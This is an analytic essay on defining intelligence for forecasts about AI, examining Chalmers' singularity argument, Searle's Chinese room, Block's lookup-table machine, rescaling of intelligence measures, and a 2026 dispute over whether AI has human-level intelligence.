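This objection is right, and it matters in arguments about danger. Suppose a system beats every human at mathematics and programming. A worried observer calls it superintelligent because of its test results and concludes that it would achieve whatever goals it had. Like the hospital manager, he has applied the word by one standard and drawn a conclusion that depends on another. *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (Vinding, 2017) points out that IQ does not measure every cognitive ability, and that cognitive abilities are only part of what enables people to achieve their goals. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* gives the example of a billion dollars, which would also help a person achieve their goals.

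A machine that fits the goal-based definition could be better than any person at achieving goals and still fail at an impossible one, or lose to a large number of people working together. Similarly, the best chess player in the world would probably lose to a decent club player if she started without her queen and both rooks.

Human-based and goal-based definitions both make some claims trivially true, and people can easily mistake those claims for forecasts, but the two kinds exclude different machines. A definition that required human-like concern would exclude a machine that could transform the world but cared about nobody. A goal-based definition would include that machine, but would exclude one that thought and felt exactly as we do and couldn't achieve anything. This second exclusion should matter to someone who worries about how people treat machines, but is acceptable to someone who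 worries about what machines will do.

The goal-based definition also leaves open the disputed questions of whether a very capable machine would be conscious or kind, and whether anyone will manage to build one.

### Human likeness as an assumption and as a finding

This argument is compatible with machines resembling people. Developers train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, on enormous amounts of human writing, so it would be surprising if the models were not human-like in some ways. When researchers test for a resemblance and find one, they learn something about the world, because the test could have found none.

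Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in the scores of 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 standard tests. Eight of the tests had enough overlapping data to compare, and all 28 pairs of them correlated positively. Across five tests that the same 19 models had taken, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

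The pattern is human-like, though stronger than in people, and it may have a different cause. Later models tend to be better than earlier ones at everything, which would produce positive correlations on its own, just as vocabulary would correlate with jumping ability in a group of toddlers and teenagers. Krakauer adds that developers train their models on overlapping data and optimise them for well-known tests. The pattern may also be weakening. On four of the tests, the single factor's share fell from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, although the later figure is based on only four models.

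The same caution applies to moral behaviour. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that, among AI systems now in use, more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that a highly capable model without it does not show the same agreement. The correlation therefore gives reason to expect good behaviour from future systems only if developers continue the training and it keeps working.

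Human-sounding conversation is even weaker evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, for seeing a human-like mind in human-like text that doesn't provide enough evidence of one. A model trained on human writing can produce sentences about being curious because curious people wrote so many of them, whether or not it is curious itself. Researchers could better test for curiosity by ignoring those sentences and watching whether the system looks for information when nothing in its task or training rewards it for doing so.

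## Should a definition track the effects that matter to people?

We can also choose a definition of intelligence by asking which one helps us reason about what machines might do to the world. David Chalmers does this in his 2010 paper on the *singularity*, a rapid rise in intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one.

One of David Chalmers's arguments that machines will reach the human level is that engineers will eventually be able to emulate a human brain. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had objected that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he can set their objection aside because he stipulates that intelligence is to be "measured wholly in terms of behaviour and behavioural dispositions", where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. He measures it this way because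 systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the rest of the world, whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. For example, a working vaccine designed by a machine would protect people even if the machine understood nothing about it.

The stipulation is separate from Chalmers' theory of mind. He believes that duplicating our outputs would not be enough to give a system the important internal aspects of a human mind, but that it would have them if it also duplicated our internal computational structure. He is also sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond physical processes.

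The stipulated definition covers a machine's outputs but not their effects. Under this definition, a machine in a locked room that printed brilliant designs nobody read would be just as intelligent as one whose designs every government adopted. "Superintelligent machines will transform the world" is therefore a prediction rather than true by definition, and it could be false if, for example, nobody acted on what the machines produced.

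Chalmers does not define intelligence as optimization power either, although both ideas ignore what goes on inside a system. He starts by assuming that some measure gives every system a value for intelligence, without saying how to calculate it. He doesn't rank outcomes, ask how improbable a result is, or require an intelligent system to have goals. Later in the paper he considers an AI that answers our questions but has no goals of its own. When he turns to systems that do have goals, he calls the idea that they have goals a working assumption that may be a sort of anthropomorphism.

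### The premise that carries the argument

Chalmers' argument has three premises. The first is that there will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters could include a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines.

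The third premise depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence multiplies by about 117 after 50 generations. But if the returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

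The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases in intelligence would reach a limit. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his definitions already excluded such a series, because they count a machine as the next in line only if it is more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed amount. This answers McDermott's original objection but doesn't make an explosion any more likely. If returns diminish, the definitions still hold, but the next machine is never built. Chalmers accepts that one can question whether it will be, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis. He finds the thesis plausible, partly because small differences in ability between people can lead to very large differences in what they design, as when he compares Turing, whose designs led to the computer, with an average person,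 who designs nothing of importance.

### An explosion without intelligence

Some researchers deny that any single property deserves to be called intelligence, so Chalmers also states his argument without the word, using two capacities, G and H. G is *self-amplifying*, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it. His example is programming ability. H is a capacity we care about, such as a specific reasoning ability, that rises when G rises far enough. If we can build a system with more G than we have, then G will explode, and H with it, unless something prevents it.

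Chalmers says that we care about the singularity because we care about capacities such as doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these capacities do not amplify themselves. For example, being better at bringing about peace does not in itself make a machine better at building other machines that can do so. We can expect an explosion in such a capacity only if it is connected to one that does amplify itself.

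He makes this precise at the end of the paper's third section. Each capacity gets a *parameter*, a function that assigns every cognitive system a positive number, with higher numbers for systems that have more of the capacity. He then defines two ways in which one parameter can follow another:

- G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b). If one system has twice as much G as another, it has at least twice as much H.
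- G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level y, there is some level x such that any system with G above x has H above y. Enough G will produce any amount of H, but "enough" may be a great deal.

A further parameter, G′, is the highest G that a system could give to something it creates. G is self-amplifying, relative to us, if our G′ is higher than our G and if G strictly tracks G′ in the systems "downstream" from us. These are the systems we build, the systems they build, and so on, with G rising each time.

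The proof is short. Call ourselves AI₀. We can build a system AI₁ with more G than we have, and δ is the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). Because G strictly tracks G′, AI₁ can give its own creation at least δ times as much G as we could give ours. It can therefore build an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G. Repeating the step n times gives

G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ · G(AI₀).

Since δ is greater than 1, G will pass any level you like, absent defeaters. If G loosely tracks H, then H will too.

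The proof does not require the process to continue forever. If a hundredfold increase in G is enough to matter, the number of generations needed is the logarithm of 100 to the base δ. With δ = 1.1, that is 49 generations. If H reaches the level we care about only after G has risen a thousandfold, it takes 73 generations.

### How much H does an explosion in G produce?

The difference between strict and loose tracking is large. Imagine a program that plays a game with two possible moves in every position. Let G be the number of positions it can examine and H the number of moves it can look ahead. To see one move further, the program has to examine twice as many positions, so H = log₂ G. Suppose the first program examines 1,024 positions, which lets it see 10 moves ahead, and G then grows by 10% a generation:

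| Generation | G | H if it grew in proportion to G | H = log₂ G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,656 | 26 | 11.4 |
| 50 | about 120,000 | 1,174 | 16.9 |
| 100 | about 14 million | about 138,000 | 23.8 |

After 50 generations, G has multiplied by 117 while H has risen by only 6.9. G loosely tracks H here, since H will eventually pass any level. But the programs would need 7,200 generations to multiply H by 100. If each generation took a month, G would grow a hundredfold in about four years, while H would take 600 years.

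Chalmers argues informally that AI++ will arrive soon after AI+, but the formal version of his argument gives no timeframe. Loose tracking between G and H is enough to prove that H will explode at some point, but not nearly enough to show that anyone now alive will see it. Estimating when it will happen requires knowing how steeply H rises with G, which nobody has measured for most of the capacities on Chalmers' list.

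Some capacities can't satisfy even loose tracking. If H is the share of patients a doctor diagnoses correctly, it can't exceed 100%, however much G increases. Raising H from 80% to 99% would still save a great many lives, although it could never count as an explosion.

### Do the capacities rise together outside humans?

In Chalmers' first version of the argument, intelligence is both G and H. That works best if there is a general intelligence, usually written *g*, that is central to cognitive ability and correlates with many other capacities. Chalmers notes that this view is widely held but disputed, and cites the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that *g* is a statistical artefact.

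If people had 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each mental test drew equally on 500 of them chosen at random, any two tests would share about 250 skills, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.5. A researcher who applied factor analysis, the usual method for finding g, would then find a strong common factor even though no general ability existed. Scores could rise together because of a common cause or because of some other causal structure, and factor analysis alone cannot show which. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews this criticism. Treating g only as shorthand for the correlations avoids the problem.

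Others doubt that the tests measure anything so fundamental. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan and many others regard intelligence tests as snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring complained that intelligence is "what the tests test".

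Chalmers' version with G and H avoids settling this dispute, but it still needs one capacity to rise with another, and a correlation among people is poor evidence of that. People with large vocabularies also tend to do well at puzzles, but someone who memorises 5,000 new words will probably not get better at puzzles. The argument concerns a series of machines that engineers deliberately improve in one respect. If they keep selecting for programming ability, other abilities may or may not improve too.

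Chalmers also warns that a measure that correlates with certain capacities in humans may not do so in machines, and that even a good measure of intelligence might correlate well with the ability to calculate and badly with wisdom. In a later conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, published as Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he said that all human minds that have ever existed occupy "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. Krakauer's finding that language models' test scores also rise together is evidence about one more part of that space, and that part is close to the human one because the models learned from human writing.

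Chalmers offers two reasons not to give up on the correlations. First, they need to hold only for some type of system that we can build, not for every possible system, because engineers could then keep building that type. Second, G need not bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems with H. A brilliant designer of machines may be miserable, but it might still be able to design happy ones. The second reason is weaker than it looks because it concerns only what machines could create. Whether the future will contain happy machines also depends on what their designers want, as Chalmers partly acknowledges when he adds that the designers must choose to use this ability.

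Chalmers calls it an open question how far various capacities will correlate, but he suspects that enough of them will to make any intelligence explosion interesting. This seems a reasonable guess for science and engineering, which rely on much the same skills as designing machines, but there is little reason to extend it to wisdom or peacemaking.

### Changing the scale

Even if everyone agreed on which of two machines is more intelligent, they could disagree about whether intelligence was exploding. In the series where G grows by 10% a generation, log₂ G rises by about 0.14 each generation, so reporting log₂ G instead of G turns the explosion into a straight line. The machines, their order and their abilities stay the same. Chalmers acknowledges that for almost any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails.

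Rescaling can also make steady progress look like an explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) gives the example of a world that consists only of chess. Perfect play is possible in principle, so intelligence there, I, has an upper limit, which we can call 1. If chess programs improve steadily toward that limit, there is no explosion on this scale. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, one at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the scores go to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that is 0.001 better seems only a tiny bit more intelligent.

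The definition of AI++ has the same problem, because it requires a machine to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose the mouse scores 1 and the human 100. AI++ then begins at 199 if "as far beyond" means an equal difference, or at 10,000 if it means an equal ratio. If each generation of machines scores 10% higher than the last, machines that start at 100 would reach 199 in 8 generations and 10,000 in 49.

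Chalmers responds by restricting his argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical paper, similarly defines the singularity as exponential growth in intelligence on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". Neither explains how to recognise such a scale. Intuition helps somewhat with mice and people, but hardly at all with machines far more intelligent than us, which are the ones the argument concerns. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the difficulty of measuring intelligence among the arguments against an explosion. More accurately, the difficulty makes the claim unclear, since changing the scale can either create or remove an explosion.

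Looking at effects works better. If we want to know what machines will do for medicine, we can count the patients who recover, and we already know why we care about each of them. We could also take the logarithm of that number, but this would not change how many people get well.

However, effects need not be proportional to scores on any scale. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to the upper limit of universal intelligence, a minute advantage might decide which of them survives or holds power, much as a split second decides a winner-take-all race. Similarly, for the game-playing programs, a rise in H from 10 to 16.9 looks small beside a 117-fold rise in G, but a program that searches nearly 17 moves ahead might beat one that searches 10 in almost every game.

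### Dennett's objection and Hutter's complaint

Dennett (2012) responded to Chalmers' paper in a commentary, *The Mystery of David Chalmers*. According to Chalmers, Dennett's only concrete objection to the argument was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about, so the conclusion, if it follows, will still be enormously significant. He added that the argument might also work for a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise, and that Dennett had given no reason to reject any of the premises.

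Chalmers' reply is right about some measures. If we define H as the ability to cure human diseases, the measure is as human-centred as possible, and an explosion in it would matter to everybody. But a measure can be human-centred without capturing anything we care about in a machine. If a machine's memory for digits exploded, almost nobody would have a reason to care, because, as with the pocket calculator, this need not indicate anything about its other abilities. Dennett's objection is therefore strong against measures we value for what they indicate in people, but weak against measures of an effect we value for itself.

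Hutter agrees with nearly everything in Chalmers' paper but complains that it "cleverly circumvents a proper discussion or definition of intelligence". He reads Chalmers as arguing that there is something like intelligence, that many capacities correlate with it, and that these capacities might explode, so intelligence might explode too. Hutter mostly accepts this argument, but says it leaves open what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like and whether anybody would notice an explosion.

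Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If engineers speed up the programs and their world equally, the inhabitants will notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. Outsiders will soon be unable to follow what is happening. They might eventually see only noise, because information that has been compressed as far as possible looks random. Hutter asks in what sense intelligence has exploded if neither group experiences an explosion.

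Chalmers answered that both groups would probably notice something. The simulated world would probably contain some processes that had not sped up, and even a society that turned inward would probably affect the world outside. He thought that we can distinguish faster hardware from better methods reasonably well, and then stipulate which counts as a gain in intelligence. In the 2010 paper he had assumed that greater speed alone does not.

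For someone interested in effects, excluding speed from a definition of intelligence is harmless in some cases and a mistake in others. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists the objection that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. But Chalmers himself imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. Such a being might use no method that those geniuses did not, so a definition that excludes speed could leave it out despite its enormous effects.

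Hutter is right that Chalmers' argument doesn't describe what superintelligent beings would be like. A definition doesn't settle that either, though it lets Hutter ask more precise questions. Universal intelligence, the measure he devised with Legg, has an upper limit, which at face value rules out an intelligence explosion. He leaves the possibility open because nobody knows how far below the limit humans are, or how much the last small gains would matter. To answer those questions, he too has to look beyond the score at what agents with different scores could do.

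### Whose concerns select the effects?

Chalmers describes H as a capacity that "we" care about. People care about different things, so somebody has to choose among them. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart examine how authors have made such choices when defining AGI and human-level AI. They argue that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does, so calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it. They conclude that every definition of AGI involves value judgments. They don't consider this a flaw, but they object when authors present the judgments as purely technical.

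Some definitions and tests track money, the plainest example of an effect that matters to people. In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". A machine might meet this definition even if it couldn't do unpaid work, such as looking after a sick parent at home. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Because only the money counts, a machine could pass through fraud and would fail if it spent the $100,000 on curing malaria and gave the cure away.

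Whether a definition should cover physical tasks or groups of systems is less obvious. The engineer Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee. The framework *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, leaves physical tasks out, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find no explanation for this choice. Most tests examine one system working alone, so they don't show what a large group could do together. Bostrom refused in 1998 to count companies as superintelligent, but in 2014 he treated firms and academic communities as ways of increasing intelligence.

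Some authors try to stay neutral. Morris and colleagues say they want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best measure for one of these purposes may be a poor one for another. Someone measuring progress might give equal credit for passing exams in history and in virology, while someone assessing risks would care much more about virology. Morris and colleagues also criticise the money-making test, partly because it might encourage machines that pursue harmful aims. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this is also a value judgment, which Morris and colleagues did not state at the start.

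Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also criticize goal-based definitions. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a means to whatever ends an agent has. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify this assumption with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They suggest that intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. An agent with this ability could question its instructions and refuse bad ones. They fear that researchers who leave it out of the definition will build obedient machines that can't question anything.

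This is a fair point about what researchers choose to build, since definitions influence that choice. But it is a poor reason to change the meaning of a word that people use for forecasting, because "an intelligent machine will refuse bad instructions" would then be true by definition. People can want machines that question their instructions, and test for that ability, without calling it intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves note that settling an open empirical question by definition is bad practice, though they are discussing whether machines need human-like processes to get human-like results.

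Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also ask who should make the choices. The people now defining AGI are mostly those with the most influence over the technology, while the people it is most likely to harm have little say. They compare this with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also has to select what to include in its reports. Developed nations supply 89% of the government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers. Explaining the choices in public would not be enough, because most readers lack the expertise to work out what a different choice would have meant for them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider experts indispensable, so instead of a referendum on every question, they point to elected representatives and citizens' assemblies as ways to combine expertise with public participation.

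The public can legitimately decide which effects to measure, but not how large those effects are, just as the Gallup poll Turing imagined couldn't settle whether machines think. An assembly could vote, for example, that caring for the sick should count for as much as writing software. Finding out how well a machine does either would still take tests and experience.

The disagreement is also smaller for some effects than for others. People who disagree about the value of paid work will nearly all want to know whether a machine could help someone start a pandemic. Researchers can name such effects directly, without a general definition of intelligence. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of terms used in the field, separates terms based on AI's impact on society from terms based on specific dangerous capabilities.

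When people's values conflict, a single score hides it. Suppose one system scores 90 for software and 20 for nursing, while another scores 40 and 80. An investor who gives software 80% of the weight rates the first system at 76 and the second at 48. A hospital that gives nursing 80% rates them at 34 and 72. Neither is wrong about the machines, and if the tester publishes the separate scores, each can see why the other disagrees.

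## Can something achieve goals without understanding and still be intelligent?

Suppose a hospital uses a program that translates doctors' instructions into Chinese as well as a professional interpreter would. We can ask whether the program is "intelligent", which depends on what the word means. We can also ask whether it has a mind and understands the instructions as an interpreter would. Finally, we can ask what it can do, such as whether patients who read its translations take the right dose. These questions can have different answers. If the translations are right, patients can take the right dose even if the program understands nothing about medicine.

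People who think intelligence requires understanding can accept all of this. In their view, good results are evidence of intelligence but can occur without it, just as a fever is evidence of an infection but can have other causes.

### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument for an inner requirement comes from the philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) attacked what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader would conclude that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give answers of this kind.

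Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, whereas he would understand the same story in English. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because he runs the program and doesn't understand the story.

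One reply is that Searle is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is less conclusive than he thinks, because a man who memorised the rules of a chess program as operations on meaningless symbols could beat a grandmaster without knowing that he was playing chess. A process can therefore have a feature that the man carrying it out doesn't know about. Searle would say that understanding is different from winning at chess, and it may be, but his example doesn't prove it.

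Other critics suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, or having it simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replies that in the robot he would only receive more symbols, some of them from the camera, without knowing where they came from. For the simulated brain, he imagines a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes whose connections match those between the nerve cells. He argues that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

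Searle denies that a program is sufficient for thought, whatever it runs on, but he doesn't claim that only humans can think. He says that machines can obviously think, because we are machines. He allows that Martians made of different material might have minds too, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

Searle's argument is about whether a system has a mind. It gives no reason to expect a computer to fail at any task, because Searle assumes that its answers are perfect. It doesn't show that the computer is unintelligent unless we also assume that intelligence requires understanding, which someone with a goal-based definition would deny.

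### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being more intelligent than someone else.

Block first removes the human judge from Turing's test, since a simple program might fool the judge. He considers the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. The definition has to refer to a capacity because an intelligent person may be paralysed or have a reason to act stupid.

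He then describes a machine that has this capacity. A large team of programmers lists every typed conversation of up to an hour in which at least one party always responds sensibly. They might choose the responses that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. It will respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

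Block argues that the machine is unintelligent because it only looks up its replies in a table. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He accepts that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could be intelligent in its own right, even though people designed it, just as we are although our parents produced us. He adds in a footnote that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers.

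One objection is that Block has just given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in the other game, so the grandmasters are playing each other. We would think Jones a genius until we learned how he did it, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the word already allows for misleading performances. But giving Jones only one opponent would easily expose him, and he would never have counted as intelligent under a goal-based definition that requires success in many environments. The table is a much better counterexample, because no further conversation within the hour would expose it.

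Like Searle, Block doesn't require human-like thought. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out only one way of producing behaviour.

### The size of the table

The machine's weakness is its size. Imagine a much simpler conversation in which the other person can only say "yes" or "no". Each additional input doubles the number of possible sequences:

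| Yes-or-no inputs | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A table with one entry for each sequence of 20 inputs would fit on any phone. For 100 inputs, a computer filling in a billion entries a second would need about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

Real conversations have far more possibilities. Block starts from an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

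Block points out that the programmers could save a lot of space by storing the conversations as a tree, with shared openings stored once and only one reply to each remark. If 50 of the 100 sentences come from the other person, the tree would still have about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. He also suggests using a vocabulary of 850 words, or imitating an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening, but he admits that these tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

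Block's main reply is that the machine doesn't have to be buildable. If a definition is supposed to give the meaning of "intelligent", one possible case that fits it but isn't intelligent refutes it. This is right about definitions that report ordinary usage, but it is much less damaging to an explication, which may give odd results in cases that don't matter for its purpose. Block considers this defence too, and replies that nobody had offered the slightest reason to think that defining intelligence by behaviour would be fruitful in psychology. That may have been fair, but Chalmers' behavioural definition is meant for judging what machines would do to the world, and a machine too large to exist in the universe doesn't matter for that purpose.

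### Does efficiency answer Block?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which the resources needed multiply with every step. Measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used would also penalise Block's lookup table.

The difference in resources can be very large. Suppose the task is to say after each input whether the number of "yes" inputs so far is odd or even. A machine can do this indefinitely with one bit of memory, by switching between "odd" and "even" whenever it gets a "yes". A table that gives the same answers for 100 inputs needs about 10³⁰ entries. Their answers alone wouldn't distinguish the two, but a definition of intelligence that required efficiency would rate the first much higher.

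Block makes three replies. First, he argues that requiring efficiency concedes his point, because efficiency depends on what goes on inside the machine. He is right that such a definition is no longer purely about behaviour. But the concession is small, since we can measure a machine's memory and running time without knowing whether it understands anything.

His second reply is a dilemma. If intelligence only requires postponing the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it requires avoiding the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because our brains may also use methods that would become unmanageable on longer tasks. This is a good objection to a sharp cut-off, but not to ranking a system higher when it gets the same results with fewer resources.

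Third, Block objects that the requirement is ad hoc and that other counterexamples may get around it. He describes a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating how every particle in your body moves. It solves the same equations over and over, so a longer conversation needn't cause a combinatorial explosion. He thinks this computer arguably isn't intelligent either, but admits he hasn't made the full case. Many people will find it harder to dismiss as unintelligent than the table, because something in it corresponds to every process in your brain.

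There is a simpler reason to doubt that inefficiency makes the table mindless. A ticket machine that has to answer only five questions might best use a table of five entries. No other method would be much more efficient, yet nobody supposes that the ticket machine thinks. Inefficiency makes Block's machine impractical, but it doesn't answer his question about what has thought or reason. If we want to know what machines will be able to do, though, the impracticality is enough, because it means that any machine we meet that can talk sensibly for an hour about anything must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

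The table's makers also couldn't learn anything from it that they hadn't put into it. If nobody knows how to cure a disease, the programmers can't knowingly include the cure as a sensible reply. A machine that found a cure would therefore have an ability that Block's team couldn't give it by listing conversations they already recognised as sensible.

### Understanding and embodiment

Two commentaries on Chalmers' 2010 paper challenged his argument for an intelligence explosion by appealing to consciousness or the body. Awret (2012) reports in *Introduction*, the symposium's opening essay, that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denied that the brain is a computer and considered consciousness crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. The AI researcher Francis Heylighen objected that the brain does more than process symbols and can't be separated from its surroundings. He expected an AI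 confined to a virtual world to be much less capable, and doubted that anyone could simulate senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years.

Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't depend on equating intelligence with information processing. If intelligence means understanding instead, we can still argue that people will create a machine with human-level understanding and then improve on it, and that machines with greater understanding will create others with even more. If intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can put the AI in a robot surrounded by other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. He allowed an extra century for this, calling his estimate "seat-of-the-pants".

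The reply about bodies is a good one because Heylighen's objection concerns what an AI could do without the right surroundings. Supplying those surroundings would answer it, if engineers can manage it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly treats chatbots' limited perceptual and social awareness as a current shortcoming that many people are working to overcome. Searle would object that a body adds no understanding, but Heylighen's objection is about capability and doesn't depend on whether the AI understands.

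Chalmers could set Searle's doubts aside in his argument from brain emulation only because he measured intelligence by behaviour. If intelligence means understanding, the emulation also has to understand. Searle's water-pipe example is meant to show that it might not, so Chalmers would have to defend his belief that it would.

His other main reason for expecting human-level AI holds up better. Evolution produced beings that understand, by a natural process, so people may be able to produce them too. Searle could accept this, since he allows that an artificial machine with the right physical powers could think. Greenfield could too, unless she believes that no engineer could reproduce those powers. Her claim that the brain isn't a computer is a separate objection to emulation. If it is true, an emulation might not behave like a person, which would matter under either definition.

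### The dispute over human-level intelligence in 2026

In February 2026, the disagreement moved from imagined machines to existing ones. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that AI already does. They started from a common definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance in each.

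Chen and colleagues relied on accumulated evidence instead of a single test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second includes winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judged that the best language models had reached the first two, and noted that few humans reach the third. They argued that we don't look inside other people's heads to check for understanding, so we shouldn't require such a check for machines.

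The philosopher Edward Feser replied within days in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), which makes three complaints about the definition. It is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence. It is too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence would also satisfy it. And it mentions things that intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science, instead of intelligence itself. Feser takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another.

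The circularity is easy to fix by listing the tasks, but the second complaint is more serious. Feser compares Chen and colleagues to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found some. Fool's gold would also pass, so the miner hasn't shown that he has gold, even if he does. Feser says that a definition that counts any successful performance begs the question in the same way, because it can't settle whether the performance is real intelligence or an imitation.

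This is correct if the question is whether AI has a mind. Chen and colleagues could reply that they stipulated a definition of intelligence and found that machines fit it, without assuming in advance what the machines can do. But they also wrote that our "understanding of mind" would never be the same, which doesn't follow from a finding about tasks.

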